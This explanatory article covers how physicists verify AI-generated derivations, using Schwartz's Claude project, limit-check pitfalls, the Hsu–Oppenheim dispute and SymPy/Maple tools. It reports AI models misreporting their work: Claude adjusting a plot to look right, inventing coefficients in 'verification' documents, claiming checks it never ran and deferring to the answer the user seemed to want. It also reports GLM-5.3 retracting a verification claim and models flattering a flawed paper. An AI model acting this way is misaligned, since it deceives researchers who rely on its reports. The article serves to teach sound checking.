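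### The soft contribution

In another version of the work, Claude had simply asserted that a soft gluon with energy ω raises C by an amount proportional to ω/Q. Schwartz thought that the setup looked wrong and told it to start again from scratch. Claude then found that the contribution is quadratic in the direction of the gluon out of the plane. For a gluon at an angle ψ above the plane, the increase is

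(3/2)(ω/Q) sin²ψ.

This follows from the same sum of p²/E as the jet result. The increase is still proportional to the gluon's energy, so checking that it vanishes as ω goes to zero would not have exposed the mistake. Checking a gluon within the plane would have, because such a gluon can't raise C. The December draft already has the correct form.

### The plot that was too good

Physicists estimate the uncertainty in a resummed prediction by varying the hard, jet and soft scales and seeing how much the result changes. Schwartz asked Claude for a plot with an uncertainty band that included all three variations. Claude dropped the hard variation as too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

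Schwartz doesn't say how he discovered this. Checking limits of the formula would not have helped, because the plot could be wrong even if the formula was right. A reliable test is to recompute the curve and the band from the formula, varying one scale at a time. The January paper gives the range for each variation, with the hard scale running from half of Q to twice Q. The uncertainty is about 15 to 20 per cent near the shoulder. The correct curve isn't perfectly smooth, because the a² terms leave a small jump at C = 3/4.

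At this point Schwartz concluded that he had to check every step himself. The final plot resembles the false one, so comparing the two by eye would not have shown which was right.

### Verification documents and simplified code

When Schwartz asked Claude to confirm that its formulas expanded correctly to fixed order, it repeatedly produced "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. When he challenged one of them, Claude conceded that it had invented terms and quoted a line from the document saying that the coefficients "are constructed to satisfy" a consistency condition. That line describes a way of choosing the coefficients, so it isn't evidence that they are right.

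Schwartz evidently found the problem by reading the document. The check Claude was supposed to perform would also have exposed it. That check involves expanding the formula exactly as printed and comparing each coefficient with the one calculated directly, without taking either number from any other source.

Claude's code had a similar fault. Schwartz gave Claude a guide for programming a more accurate resummation, but Claude replaced the formula with a simpler one, the fixed-order result multiplied by a suppression factor. When all the scales are equal, that factor is 1 and the code correctly returns the fixed-order result. But it would do so even if the factor were wrong when the scales differ. Claude admitted that the agreement was trivial only after hours of debugging. A better test is to compare the code with the full formula at unequal scales.

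### The leftover log(4π)

One error defeated Claude, GPT and Gemini alike. Quantum field theory calculations produce infinite terms, which physicists make manageable by working in 4 − 2ε dimensions and letting ε go to zero at the end. The infinity then appears in the combination

1/ε + ln(4π) − γ_E,

where γ_E ≈ 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The usual convention, MS-bar, subtracts all three terms. If a calculation subtracts only 1/ε, a ln(4π) of about 2.53 stays in the result.

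Schwartz had all three models check the detailed calculations and treated agreement as a good sign, but his own review still found a few places where all of them had missed terms. None seemed to use MS-bar correctly, and none could resolve the leftover logarithm. He doesn't say where the logarithm occurred or what exposed it.

Leaving 4π out of one factor's convention amounts to changing μ² in that factor alone, and the check that would find the error depends on the factor's logarithms. If the factor contains ln²μ², the change produces an extra single logarithm, and the μ-dependence no longer cancels. If it contains only ln μ², the change shifts a constant. Neither scale independence nor the EVENT2 comparison would detect that shift, so someone would have to compare the constant with a published value in the same convention.

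### How Claude responded to requests for checks

Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks to run, including scale independence and the fixed-order limit. Once he named a check, Claude understood even a brief instruction and finished in about five minutes. The difficulty was mostly in choosing the checks, and someone without Schwartz's training might not have known what to ask for.

Claude also said "verified" when it had not checked, and it often stopped looking after finding one error. If Schwartz pressed it for a long time on a single point, it tended to give the answer he seemed to want. When he questioned a ln 3 term, Claude admitted it had been "masking the problem" instead of solving it.

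He responded with more specific demands, asking Claude whether it had honestly checked everything or telling it to verify every step line by line. He repeated "Check again" until Claude found nothing new. Before each new section of the paper, he had it compare the text with its task notes one file at a time, which often turned up formulas that didn't match. He also had it write out every calculation in much more detail than the paper needed.

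Schwartz kept a file of standing instructions that banned phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" because they could be used to skip steps. Claude had to show the calculation or write "I don't know". The rule addresses the fault in the December draft, which used a consistency condition to get the soft factor instead of deriving it. But he reports that the file helped only a little.

Asking Claude repeatedly to look for errors has limits too. After a couple of days of corrections, it found no more when asked, but the false plot and the wrong factorization formula had not yet been discovered.

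GLM-5.3, a newer model from another developer, showed the same habit in a record from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems. At one step the agent noted that it had reproduced the Schwinger rate, the rate at which a strong electric field creates pairs of particles. Over a hundred steps later it wrote that it could not "honestly claim verification" of that rate. A later output in the same record gives a simulated number of pairs 39 times the theoretical number.

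### Slips in the January paper

Even after Schwartz's checks, the January paper has misprints or algebra slips that quick tests expose. The most noticeable concerns the coefficient of ln²c in the a² term, which should be AD. As printed, the double-logarithm terms in the jet and soft factors cancel when added at μ = Q, which would make the coefficient zero. The paper then expands R as

R = 1 − 2aD ln²c + …,

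which would make it 2AD. The final line nevertheless has AD. That value agrees with Catani and Webber, and it is also what the paper's full exponential gives, so the error is in the intermediate lines. One of those lines is the expansion that the paper presents as a consistency check.

The exact formula for the distribution below the shoulder is missing the colour factor C_F = 4/3, so at C = 3/4 it gives a height of 5.73 instead of 7.64. The paper also gives nᵢ·nⱼ, which equals 1 − cos θ for two jets at an angle θ, as 3. The correct value for jets at 120 degrees is 3/2, as an appendix states. The derivation of the jet result attributes the effect to the part of the splitting within the plane, although the final formula correctly gives zero for splitting within the plane.

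These slips don't change the logarithmic coefficients that the paper compares with EVENT2, but they matter to anyone who copies an intermediate formula into another calculation.

### How far the account applies

All of this comes from one expert, Schwartz, working on one problem, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published his account. He describes selected errors and doesn't say how often each kind occurred. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.5, so the frequency of such errors may be different now.

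At least one physicist who works with later models still checks every step. *Reentrance and temperature chaos in the p-spin Ising spin glass* (2026), a paper on disordered magnets, describes derivations by Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Its author wrote detailed instructions, independently verified each step and returned any problems to the models for correction.

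## When a passed check misleads

Two of the drafts described so far passed tests but were still wrong. GPT-5.2 Pro had built the soft theorem into its first graviton formula, and Claude had adjusted plots until they looked right. A wrong result can pass because the error vanishes in the case tested, because a second error cancels it there, or because the draft's author knew the answer and worked towards it. A correct result can fail if the physicist expected the wrong answer.

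### Errors that vanish in the limit

A check at a single value of a parameter, a = a₀, misses any error E of the form (a − a₀)H, where H is well behaved. Further checks shrink the set of errors that can escape, but never empty it:

- Checking at both a₀ and a₁ misses (a − a₀)(a − a₁)H.
- Checking the first n terms of an expansion around a₀ misses (a − a₀)ⁿH.
- Checking the leading term as a goes to infinity misses any error that becomes negligible beside that term.

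The Klein–Nishina draft with 1 + 2x in place of 1 + 3x escaped the leading-order checks at both low and high energy.

A draft can agree with a known expansion to every order and still omit a real physical effect. For example, e^(−1/a) shrinks faster than any power of a as a approaches zero from above, so every term in its expansion around zero is zero. Yet it equals about 0.00005 at a = 0.1 and 0.37 at a = 1. Terms like this describe quantum tunnelling, so a draft could leave out tunnelling and still pass the check.

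At a generic value of a, the check misses the error only if H happens to be zero there, which is unlikely. For example, if E is a polynomial of degree 10 in a, it has at most ten zeros, so a check at a value picked at random from a thousand will miss the error at most 1 per cent of the time.

### Two errors that cancel

The correct speed of the falling ball is (g/k)(1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ). Suppose a draft has two mistakes, a halved prefactor and a doubled exponent:

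v = (g/2k)(1 − e⁻²ᵏᵗ).

For small k, the first mistake halves the answer and the second doubles it, so the draft correctly gives a speed of gt. At long times, the exponential term goes to zero, and the draft gives a final speed of g/(2k), half the correct value.

A pair of errors like this can also mislead the person fixing the derivation. Someone who corrects the wrong exponent will see the small-k limit change from gt to gt/2, and may understandably undo the correction, thinking it was a mistake. When a sound correction makes a check fail, there is probably a second error.

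### How much a pass is worth

Probability gives a rough measure of how much a pass should count. Let p be the chance that the draft is right before the check, and q the chance that a wrong draft passes. If a right draft always passes, then after n passes that are independent of one another the chance that the draft is right is

p/(p + (1 − p)qⁿ).

If 50 of 100 drafts are right and each wrong draft has a 20 per cent chance of passing a check, all 50 right drafts pass, along with 10 wrong ones. This means 83 per cent of the drafts that pass are right. A second independent check lets through 2 of those 10 wrong drafts, which raises the figure to 96 per cent, and a third raises it to 99 per cent.

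Checks are independent if a wrong draft that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. If all three passes have the same cause, the 10 wrong drafts that pass the first check also pass the other two, and confidence stays at 83 per cent. For example, the ball formula with the wrong sign passes at small k, at t = 0 and at small t because the faulty term is negligible in all three cases.

The next table starts from even odds and varies q.

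| Chance that a wrong draft passes each check | Confidence after one pass | After three independent passes | After three passes with one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99.99% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% | 99% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% | 67% |
| 80% | 56% | 66% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The starting odds matter too. If only one draft in ten is right, which may be realistic for a long calculation, one pass at q = 20 per cent raises confidence to 36 per cent, and three independent passes raise it to 93 per cent. All these inputs are illustrative, and in practice q needs a separate estimate for each check.

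### A model that knows the textbook limit

A language model's training data probably contains the textbook limits of any well-known theory, often many times. That raises q, because the model can produce the expected limit whether or not the derivation leads there.

How much damage this does depends on what the model does when a draft fails to reproduce the limit. If it discards the draft and derives the result again from the start until one passes, then with the numbers above, 83 per cent of the drafts it hands over are right. But a physicist who repeats the check learns nothing, because every draft the model hands over will pass.

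If the model keeps the faulty derivation and changes a sign or a factor near the end, all 50 wrong drafts pass along with the 50 right ones, and a pass leaves confidence at 50 per cent. The finished formula looks the same in both cases. Nobody appears to have measured how often models do either, so it is safer to give little weight to any limit that the model could have looked up or remembered.

The same reasoning applies to drafts written by people, and to checks against any number that appears in the prompt. A check is most useful when the draft's author could not have known the answer beforehand.

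### When the expectation is wrong

The calculation so far assumed that correct drafts always pass, but a correct draft can fail if the physicist's expected answer is wrong. If 10 of the 50 correct drafts fail for this reason, along with 40 of the 50 wrong ones, then one in five failed drafts is correct. For example, physicists long presumed that single-minus gluon amplitudes vanish, and a physicist who relied on that presumption would have rejected a correct formula.

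A common cause is a singular limit, in which the result does not approach the result of the simpler theory. Often the trouble is that two limits give different answers depending on which comes first. For the falling ball, the speed divided by its value in a vacuum is

v/(gt) = (1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ)/(kt).

The ratio is 1 at every time if k goes to zero first, but 0 for every k, however small, if t goes to infinity first. Both answers are correct, but the vacuum formula is a good approximation only for times much shorter than 1/k, and applying it to later times will give wrong predictions.

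### Gravity with a very light graviton

In general relativity the graviton has no mass. The simplest theory that gives it a mass m is Fierz–Pauli theory. In 1970 van Dam and Veltman, and independently Zakharov, found that the predictions of this theory do not approach those of general relativity as m goes to zero, although a physicist would naturally expect them to.

Babichev and Deffayet (2013), in *An introduction to the Vainshtein mechanism*, derive the difference from the strength of the attraction between two sources. Apart from a common factor, it is

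S·T − c × (trace of S) × (trace of T).

S and T are the tensors (tables of numbers) that describe each source's energy, momentum and pressure. S·T is the sum of the products of their entries, and the trace is a particular sum of the diagonal entries. The constant c is 1/2 for a massless graviton and 1/3 for a massive one, whatever its mass.

For two slow bodies of masses M₁ and M₂, both products equal M₁M₂. The attraction is therefore proportional to M₁M₂/2 in the massless theory and 2M₁M₂/3 in the massive one, so the massive theory's attraction is 4/3 as strong. For light the trace is zero, so c makes no difference. But experimenters fix Newton's constant by measuring the force between bodies, so the constant must be 3/4 as large in the massive theory to match those measurements. Starlight passing the Sun then bends 3/4 as much as in general relativity. *Theoretical Aspects of Massive Gravity*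 (2011) gives the angle as 3GM/b instead of 4GM/b, where b is the distance of closest approach. For light grazing the Sun, the angle is about 1.3 arcseconds instead of 1.75, and measurements agree with the larger value.

*Infrared-modified gravities and massive gravitons* (2008) explains that the factor of 3/4 arises because a massive graviton has five polarisations and a massless one has two. The extra three remain as m shrinks, and one of them still pulls bodies together but has no effect on light. Photons are a poor guide here because a very light photon behaves like a massless one.

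In 1972 Arkady Vainshtein replied that the calculation had used an approximation outside its range. Fierz–Pauli theory is linear, meaning that it ignores the effect of gravity on itself. Vainshtein found that in a nonlinear version the linear approximation fails within a certain distance of the source. *On the Vainshtein mechanism in the minimal model of massive gravity* (2014) gives this distance, in units where m is an inverse length, as

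(R/m⁴)^(1/5) or (R/m²)^(1/3),

depending on the theory. R is the source's Schwarzschild radius, about 3 km for the Sun. Both distances grow without limit as m goes to zero, so the smaller the mass, the larger the region where the linear result is useless. If 1/m is comparable to the size of the observable universe, even the second and smaller distance is roughly 400 light-years for the Sun. The whole solar system is well inside it. For that reason *The Vainshtein mechanism in the Decoupling Limit of massive gravity* (2009) concludes that the light-bending argument does not rule out massive gravity.

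Vainshtein proposed, but did not prove, that the nonlinear effects restore general relativity inside this distance. Later work confirmed his proposal for spherical sources in some theories, but the 2014 paper found that it fails in the "minimal" model.

The expected answer depends on which theory a draft uses. A linear calculation should give 3GM/b as m goes to zero. If it gives 4GM/b, it has an error, even though that value agrees with general relativity and with observation. For a nonlinear theory, the physicist has to find out whether Vainshtein's mechanism works before using general relativity as the expected answer.

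### The 2011 dispute over Higgs decay

The Higgs particle can decay into two photons although it doesn't interact with photons directly. It does so through short-lived charged particles, mainly W bosons (carriers of the weak nuclear force) and top quarks. Physicists had known the W contribution since the 1970s. If β stands for 4m_W²/m_H², where m_W and m_H are the masses of the W and the Higgs, the accepted amplitude is proportional to

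2 + 3β + 3β(2 − β)f(β),

where f(β) is arcsin²(1/√β) when β is at least 1, and a related logarithm when it is smaller.

In *Higgs Decay H → γγ through a W Loop* (2011), Gastmans, Wu and Wu obtained the same expression without the 2. The difference mattered to the search for the Higgs, then under way. In a longer paper, *Higgs Decay into Two Photons, Revisited* (2011), they calculated that the decay rate would fall by 54.2 per cent for a Higgs mass of 115 GeV.

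Gastmans and colleagues had two arguments, one of them about method. Since the Higgs has no direct interaction with photons, the sum of all the W contributions must be finite, so it should be possible to calculate it in four dimensions throughout. Earlier calculations had used dimensional regularisation, which works in n = 4 − 2ε dimensions, and Gastmans and colleagues attributed the extra 2 to that choice. They also used the unitary gauge, which contains only physical particles and needs three diagrams instead of fourteen.

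In their other argument, Gastmans and colleagues used a limiting case. They expected the decay to die away as the Higgs becomes much heavier than the W, a behaviour known as decoupling. The top-quark contribution and their formula both do this, but the accepted formula approaches 2. They called this a "rather compelling argument" for their answer, while admitting that the decoupling theorem was "not really a theorem".

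#### Why the W does not decouple

In *Higgs Decay into Two Photons through the W-boson Loop* (2011), Shifman, Vainshtein and colleagues replied that the expected answer was wrong. Making the Higgs much heavier than the W amounts to letting the W's mass go to zero, and this limit can mislead in the same way as the massless limit of massive gravity. A massive W has three polarisations, one more than a massless W. The top quark has the same number of spin states with or without mass, so it was a misleading guide.

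The third polarisation, called longitudinal, points along the direction of motion, and its vector grows as 1/m_W as the mass shrinks. The Higgs interacts with a pair of Ws in proportion to m_W². Two longitudinal Ws contribute two factors of 1/m_W, which cancel the m_W² and leave an interaction proportional to m_H². In the limit, the longitudinal W behaves as a massless, spinless charged particle. Such a particle contributes a term proportional to 2/m_H² to the two-photon amplitude, and multiplying by m_H² gives the missing 2.

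The step about the interaction doesn't depend on any treatment of infinite integrals. Shifman and colleagues pointed out that one can test it on the decay of a Higgs boson into two W bosons. That calculation has no loops, and its result stays nonzero as m_W goes to zero.

#### The opposite limit

When the Higgs is much lighter than the W, β is large and f is close to 1/β + 1/(3β²). The last term of the formula then approaches 5 − 3β. The 3β cancels, so the accepted expression approaches 7, while the version without the 2 approaches 5.

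The expected value comes from a different calculation. A very light Higgs field varies so slowly that it acts like a small change in the W's mass, so the amplitude follows from how W bosons make the strength of electric charge vary with energy. The coefficient for that effect is 7, but Vanyashin and Terentev, who first calculated it in 1965, found 20/3. Shifman and colleagues traced the missing 1/3 to an auxiliary particle introduced by the older method, so the expected value had needed correcting too.

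| Check | Accepted formula | Formula without the 2 | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs much heavier than W | 2 | 0 | 0 from decoupling, 2 from the longitudinal W |
| Higgs much lighter than W | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Gastmans and colleagues had noticed the ratio of 5/7 themselves, but compared it only with the first calculation of the decay, which they believed to be wrong.

#### Zero times infinity

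Marciano, Zhang and Willenbrock (2011), in *Higgs Decay to Two Photons*, repeated the calculation in the unitary gauge and in a family of other gauges, and got the accepted result each time. They traced the disagreement to one integral over a momentum ℓ. For a single component ℓ₁, the top line of the integrand is

ℓ² − 4ℓ₁².

In n dimensions, the average of ℓ₁² over all directions is ℓ²/n, so ℓ² − 4ℓ₁² averages to (1 − 4/n)ℓ². Gastmans and colleagues set n = 4 at the start and got zero. But the integral that multiplies 1 − 4/n grows as 1/(4 − n), so the product has a finite, nonzero limit as n approaches 4.

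Gastmans and colleagues knew the two procedures disagreed and took this as a warning about dimensional regularisation. Marciano and colleagues answered that each half of the integral is infinite, so the difference has no definite value until one specifies how to handle the infinities. Requiring gauge invariance then gives the nonzero value.

Testing the finished formula for gauge invariance could not reveal the mistake. Both versions of the formula multiply a gauge-invariant expression, so replacing a photon's polarisation with its momentum gives zero either way. The unfinished calculation had failed this test, but Gastmans and colleagues made it pass by subtracting the amplitude's value at zero photon momentum. According to Shifman and colleagues, the subtraction is unnecessary if the integral is evaluated correctly.

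#### Agreement with a shared assumption

Both sides argued about whether the other's evidence was independent. If every earlier calculation had used dimensional regularisation, their agreement could have had a single cause. Shifman and colleagues replied that their 1979 calculation had not used it.

Melnikov and Vainshtein (2016), in *Higgs boson decay to two photons and the dispersion relations*, counted at least thirteen calculations of the W contribution. Of those that followed the 2011 papers, only one agreed with Gastmans and colleagues. It used a dispersion relation, which reconstructs an amplitude from its imaginary part. Adding a real constant doesn't change the imaginary part, so the method can't determine whether the 2 belongs there. The calculation assumed that the amplitude vanishes at infinite energy. This is decoupling again, the assumption in dispute, so the calculation added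 little support.

*Dispersion theoretic calculation of the H → Z+γ amplitude* (2017) defends the assumption by arguing that the only constants in such a calculation should be the theory's masses and interaction strengths. Melnikov and Vainshtein had argued that this holds only in a formulation whose interactions behave well at high energy, which excludes the unitary gauge. In *Once more on the Higgs decay into two photons*, Gegelia and Meißner (2018) used another way of handling the infinities that respects gauge invariance and again found the accepted result. They also showed that the same ambiguous integral appears in other gauges, so the choice of gauge was not the cause.

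Experiments now favour the accepted formula too. At the measured Higgs mass of about 125 GeV, leaving out the 2 would reduce the decay rate to about 48 per cent of the standard prediction. *A measurement of the Higgs boson mass in the diphoton decay channel* (2026), from the CMS experiment at CERN, reports a two-photon signal 0.95 times the prediction, with uncertainties of 0.06 and 0.07. The formula without the 2 could fit this only if some other effect made up the difference.

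### Rules for relying on a pass

Checks test more of a formula when different terms contribute in each limit. Before running them, it helps to write the formula as a sum of terms and mark which ones contribute in each limit. A term that contributes in none of the limits is untested, however many checks pass. The light-Higgs limit was useful in the 2011 dispute because its expected value of 7 did not depend on the argument about decoupling.

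The check should also include at least one generic point, and the comparison number shouldn't depend on the step in doubt. For example, a program that evaluated the disputed Higgs integral in four dimensions, summing evenly over directions, would have returned zero and appeared to confirm the wrong formula.

A limit that isn't smooth can produce a mismatch even when the derivation is correct, so smoothness is worth checking before treating the mismatch as an error. Warning signs include a change in the number of particles or polarisations at the parameter's limiting value, an inverse power of the parameter in an intermediate step, and an approximation whose range shrinks as the limit gets closer. Trying several small values of the parameter helps to tell a slow approach from a real mismatch. In linear massive gravity, the light-bending ratio stays near 3/4 instead of approaching 1, however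 small the mass. A lost factor would look the same, so telling the two apart still requires counting the polarisations or working out the limit separately.

A passed check can mislead if the expected result was already available to the model when it drafted the derivation. Reviewers can look for that result in the prompt, the files the model could open and any web searches it made. They can't search what it retained from training in the same way, so it is safer to assume that this includes every textbook limit, and to hold back for checking at least one result that the model is unlikely to have seen.

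It also helps to change the problem so that the textbook answer is wrong. For example, if the air around the falling ball rises at speed w, the final speed is g/k − w. If the draft still gives g/k, the AI probably copied the textbook answer instead of deriving it.

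## Handing the checks to software and other models

A physicist who has chosen the checks doesn't have to carry them all out alone. A second language model can review the draft, and computer algebra can redo its steps. Teams of AI agents combine both methods. A proof checker such as Lean can test whether each step follows from the stated assumptions.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a pass leaves open |
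|---|---|---|---|
| Second model as reviewer | The draft as written | Comments or a verdict | Whether the reviewer has the same blind spot as the draft |
| Computer algebra | A formula or step, translated into code | An exact result to compare | Whether the code matches the step, and whether it was the right step to take |
| Team of agents | The problem statement | An answer and a record of reviews | Whether the agents, often copies of one model, all missed the same thing |
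| Formal proof | A theorem and its proof in a formal language | Acceptance or rejection | Whether the theorem describes the physics |

### A second model as reviewer

The physicist Stephen Hsu checks AI-generated research with a procedure he calls generate-verify. One copy of a model proposes a step, and another copy or a different model checks it for errors. Kajuri explains in *AI's First Physics Paper* that the exchange runs for a few rounds, and that if the models come to agree, the idea is probably good. Hsu's *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* reports that the results are more reliable than a single answer. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he also compares a model to a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss.

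His main example is a paper in *Physics Letters B*, *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025). Hsu credits GPT-5 with the central idea, and he used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max to calculate, find errors and write the text. In the preprint's acknowledgements, he describes a smaller role for the models, mainly checking results, formatting and exploring related work.

In ordinary quantum mechanics, the Hamiltonian, which determines how a state changes with time, doesn't depend on the state. The paper asks whether a nonlinear version, in which it does, could be consistent with relativity. Relativity allows many ways of slicing spacetime into successive moments, and predictions must not depend on the choice. Suppose that x and y are points too far apart for any signal to pass between them. Moving the slice forward at x and then at y must give the same state as moving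 it in the opposite order. GPT-5 proposed using this requirement as a test:

[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)]|Ψ⟩ = 0.

Here |Ψ⟩ is the state, δ/δσ(x) gives its rate of change as the slice moves forward at x, and the square bracket is the difference between the two orders.

Hsu's paper checks the resulting formula by making two small moves in both orders. The check reproduces the formula apart from an overall minus sign, which doesn't matter when the total has to be zero. But this check covers only the algebra, while the main criticism of the paper is about what the test measures.

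In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, Oppenheim (2025) applied the test to linear Hamiltonians as well as Hsu's nonlinear ones. A local Hamiltonian is a sum of contributions from single points, while a nonlocal one links quantities at separate points.

| | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Local | passes | passes, if operators at distant points commute |
| Nonlocal | fails | fails |

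The two columns match, so the test detects nonlocality, not nonlinearity. The local nonlinear theory, which Steven Weinberg proposed in the 1980s, is also a known bad case, because Nicolas Gisin showed in 1990 that it would allow faster-than-light signals.

Gisin's objection relies on entanglement. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two spins that always point in opposite directions, and Bob's Hamiltonian is λ⟨Z⟩Z. Z is +1 for spin up and −1 for spin down, and ⟨Z⟩ is its average in the current state. Before anyone measures, ⟨Z⟩ is zero, so Bob's Hamiltonian is zero. If Alice measures her spin and finds it up, Bob's must be down, so ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1 and his Hamiltonian immediately becomes nonzero, however far away he is. GPT-5's test misses this because the test involves neither entanglement nor measurement.

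Hsu recognised that Weinberg's theory passes if distant operators commute, meaning that the order in which they act doesn't matter. He argued that they would later stop commuting under nonlinear evolution, a claim Oppenheim calls unwarranted. A formal reply, *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (Diósi, 2026), argues that the operators continue to commute and that the original paper's central claim is therefore incorrect. Oppenheim counts faster-than-light signalling as a violation of relativity's symmetry, while Diósi holds that the symmetry survives even though causality does not. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) describes an argument like Hsu's as rebutted and agrees that locality decides the matter.

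Kajuri is milder. He considers Hsu's argument about Weinberg's theory inconclusive but thinks the test could still rule out theories whose nonlocality is hard to see. Hsu made a similar point in a comment on Oppenheim's blog. Hsu's test rejects a recent model whose designers believe it avoids Gisin's objection, so the new conditions may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks.

### Why several models can miss the same error

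Hsu's paper had passed review by several models and by the journal. Oppenheim then asked three companies' models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to review it, and none of them found the flaw until he pointed it out. His blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) describes a similar experience with a *Nature* paper on gravity and entanglement. He told a model that the paper contained at least two significant mistakes, but it couldn't find them. When he supplied his own group's critique, it agreed that the paper was fatally flawed. These tests were informal, and newer models have since replaced the ones he used.

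One likely reason is that models from different companies learn from many of the same textbooks, papers and lecture notes. If most of those texts test a theory's consistency with relativity by checking whether distant operators commute, every model will find that approach natural. An exception that appears in only a few papers is easy for all of them to miss. Kajuri gives an example. In the 1990s Torre and Varadarajan found a difficulty with evolving quantum fields between arbitrary slices of spacetime, and GPT-5 did not connect their result with Hsu's problem. (Hsu replied that the difficulty concerns widely separated slices, while his test uses only infinitesimal moves.)

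Models also tend to accept the framing of the text they are given, which Oppenheim blames on training that rewards pleasing the user. Gemini 3.0, for example, called Hsu's paper a breakthrough, then reversed its assessment as soon as Oppenheim pointed out the earlier work. GPT-5.1 was more critical and noted that the paper contributed nothing new.

A fresh copy of the same model starts without the reasoning behind the draft, so it may catch a random slip such as a dropped sign. It is less likely to catch a mistake that the model makes every time. Another company's model helps only where the two models differ, and in Schwartz's project none of the three models could resolve the leftover log(4π). Agreement among models should therefore count for less than agreement among the same number of independent checks.

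Asking a reviewing model for something specific is better than asking for a verdict. For example, a physicist can give it the problem without the draft and ask what the answer should be in a particular limit. For a proposed criterion like GPT-5's, the physicist can ask for a theory that is known to be wrong but passes it. If the model agrees with a criticism, it is worth offering a false one to see whether it agrees with that too.

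Planting errors in a correct derivation, as in the Klein–Nishina example, roughly measures how many errors a reviewer catches. The planted errors should include a conceptual mistake, such as a wrong starting formula, because a reviewer who finds a lost sign may still miss one.

A derivation can still contain simple slips after a model has reviewed it and found no problem. Oppenheim used Claude Opus 4.5 to polish his critique and simulate a round of peer review. The published version gives the size of the effect of Alice's measurement as λ/2, but his starting state gives λ/√2 if one rescales the average after the measurement, and λ/(2√2) otherwise. His argument needs only a nonzero result, so the slip doesn't affect it.

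### Checking each step with computer algebra

Computer algebra is a more independent check on the mathematics because it applies exact rules instead of predicting text. The hard part is giving it the right calculation. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) built an agent that does this with SymPy, a free Python algebra library.

They tested it on the three hardest levels of TPBench, a set of theoretical physics problems that range from undergraduate to research level. A model made 50 attempts at each problem, and the agent's job was to choose the best one. The procedure had four stages:

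1. A program evaluated each final formula at five test inputs and merged attempts that gave the same numbers.
2. The agent divided each remaining derivation into steps, about eight on average, and wrote a SymPy script for most of them.
3. It compared the output of each script with the draft and marked the whole derivation right or wrong. It repeated this ten times and averaged the marks.
4. If several attempts tied, the model compared them in pairs.

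For comparison, Gao and colleagues tested a simple verifier that prompted the model ten times to judge whether an attempt was correct, without using SymPy. They also tried choosing the most common answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| How the answer was chosen | Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 5 (11 problems) | o4-mini-high, level 5 (11 problems) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 4 (14 problems) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 4 (14 problems) |
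|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 29.3 | 21.1 | 63.3 | 13.1 |
| Simple verifier | 27.3 | 18.2 | 71.4 | 7.1 |
| Most common answer | 36.4 | 27.3 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| SymPy agent | 54.5 | 36.4 | 71.4 | 57.1 |
| Perfect choice among the 50 | 63.6 | 54.5 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

In three of the four columns, asking the model for a verdict did worse than picking a single attempt at random. The SymPy agent did much better on the hardest problems, but the numbers are small. With Gemini 2.5 Pro at level 5, it solved six problems and the simple verifier solved three. At level 4 the two tied, and choosing the most common answer did slightly better than either. Some of the agent's gain may have come from rereading the derivation step by step, which the simple verifier did not have to do.

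These scores measure how well the agent picks a good attempt out of many. A physicist with one long draft would want to know what share of its errors the agent finds, which the scores don't measure.

The agent could check algebra, derivatives, standard integrals and residues. It caught one mistake where the average of a truncated bell curve was off by a factor of σ, the curve's width. It could not check general tensor calculations or advanced path integrals, and it sometimes penalised correct steps because it couldn't verify them. It could only partly handle limits and approximations, which most special-case checks depend on.

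A derivation can pass every step-by-step check even if its starting formula is wrong. If a draft of the falling-ball problem begins with dv/dt = g + kv, which has the wrong sign on the drag term, SymPy will still confirm that v = (g/k)(eᵏᵗ − 1) solves the equation. Each script only compares one line with the next, so none of them tests whether the first line describes how a real ball falls.

Checking the finished formula directly is often simpler. A physicist can type the Klein–Nishina function B into SymPy or Mathematica and ask for its expansion at small x. A single command returns 4/3 − 8x/3 + …, without relying on a model to choose the calculation. The physicist then only has to check that the typed formula matches the draft and that the expected answer is right.

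### When the model chooses the calculation

Hell and Thiele (2026), in *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, had a model use algebra software to do calculations rather than check them. They connected Claude Opus 4.6 to Maple, a commercial algebra program, and gave it nine problems about small ripples in modified theories of gravity. Each problem required Claude to find the theory's degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can vary. A particle moving along a line has one degree of freedom, which needs two starting values, position and velocity. General relativity has two degrees of freedom at each point of space, although the field that describes gravity has ten components.

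Eight of the problems came from a recent framework, so their solutions were not in the literature. Hell and Thiele ran each problem once with each of four sets of background material.

| Background material | Problems solved out of nine |
|---|---|
| Ten worked examples | 5 |
| Three representative worked examples | 5 |
| Three worked examples, one rewritten to address earlier failures | 7 |
| A description of the method, without code | 3 |

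The main failures were in the instructions Claude gave Maple. When Claude replaced higher derivatives with simpler quantities, it often left out the constraints that make the replacement valid. It also took "flat background" to mean an expanding universe with flat space, when the phrase meant the empty spacetime of special relativity. In one run, it solved the problem correctly, judged the answer too trivial and went on to solve a different problem. Maple can't detect any of these errors, because the commands are valid mathematics.

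In one run that passed, the final summary contained a correct factor of 1/2 that was missing from the earlier derivation. Checking only the final formula would have missed the discrepancy, as with the central charge in Liu and colleagues' test.

#### Giving the model an easier case first

The rewritten example in the third set shows how a solved special case can help. One of the nine problems concerned the theory M²R/2 + βR², where R is the curvature of spacetime and M and β are constants. The rewritten example solved the same theory with M = 0. This case was simpler but still required reducing higher derivatives, the step Claude had been getting wrong.

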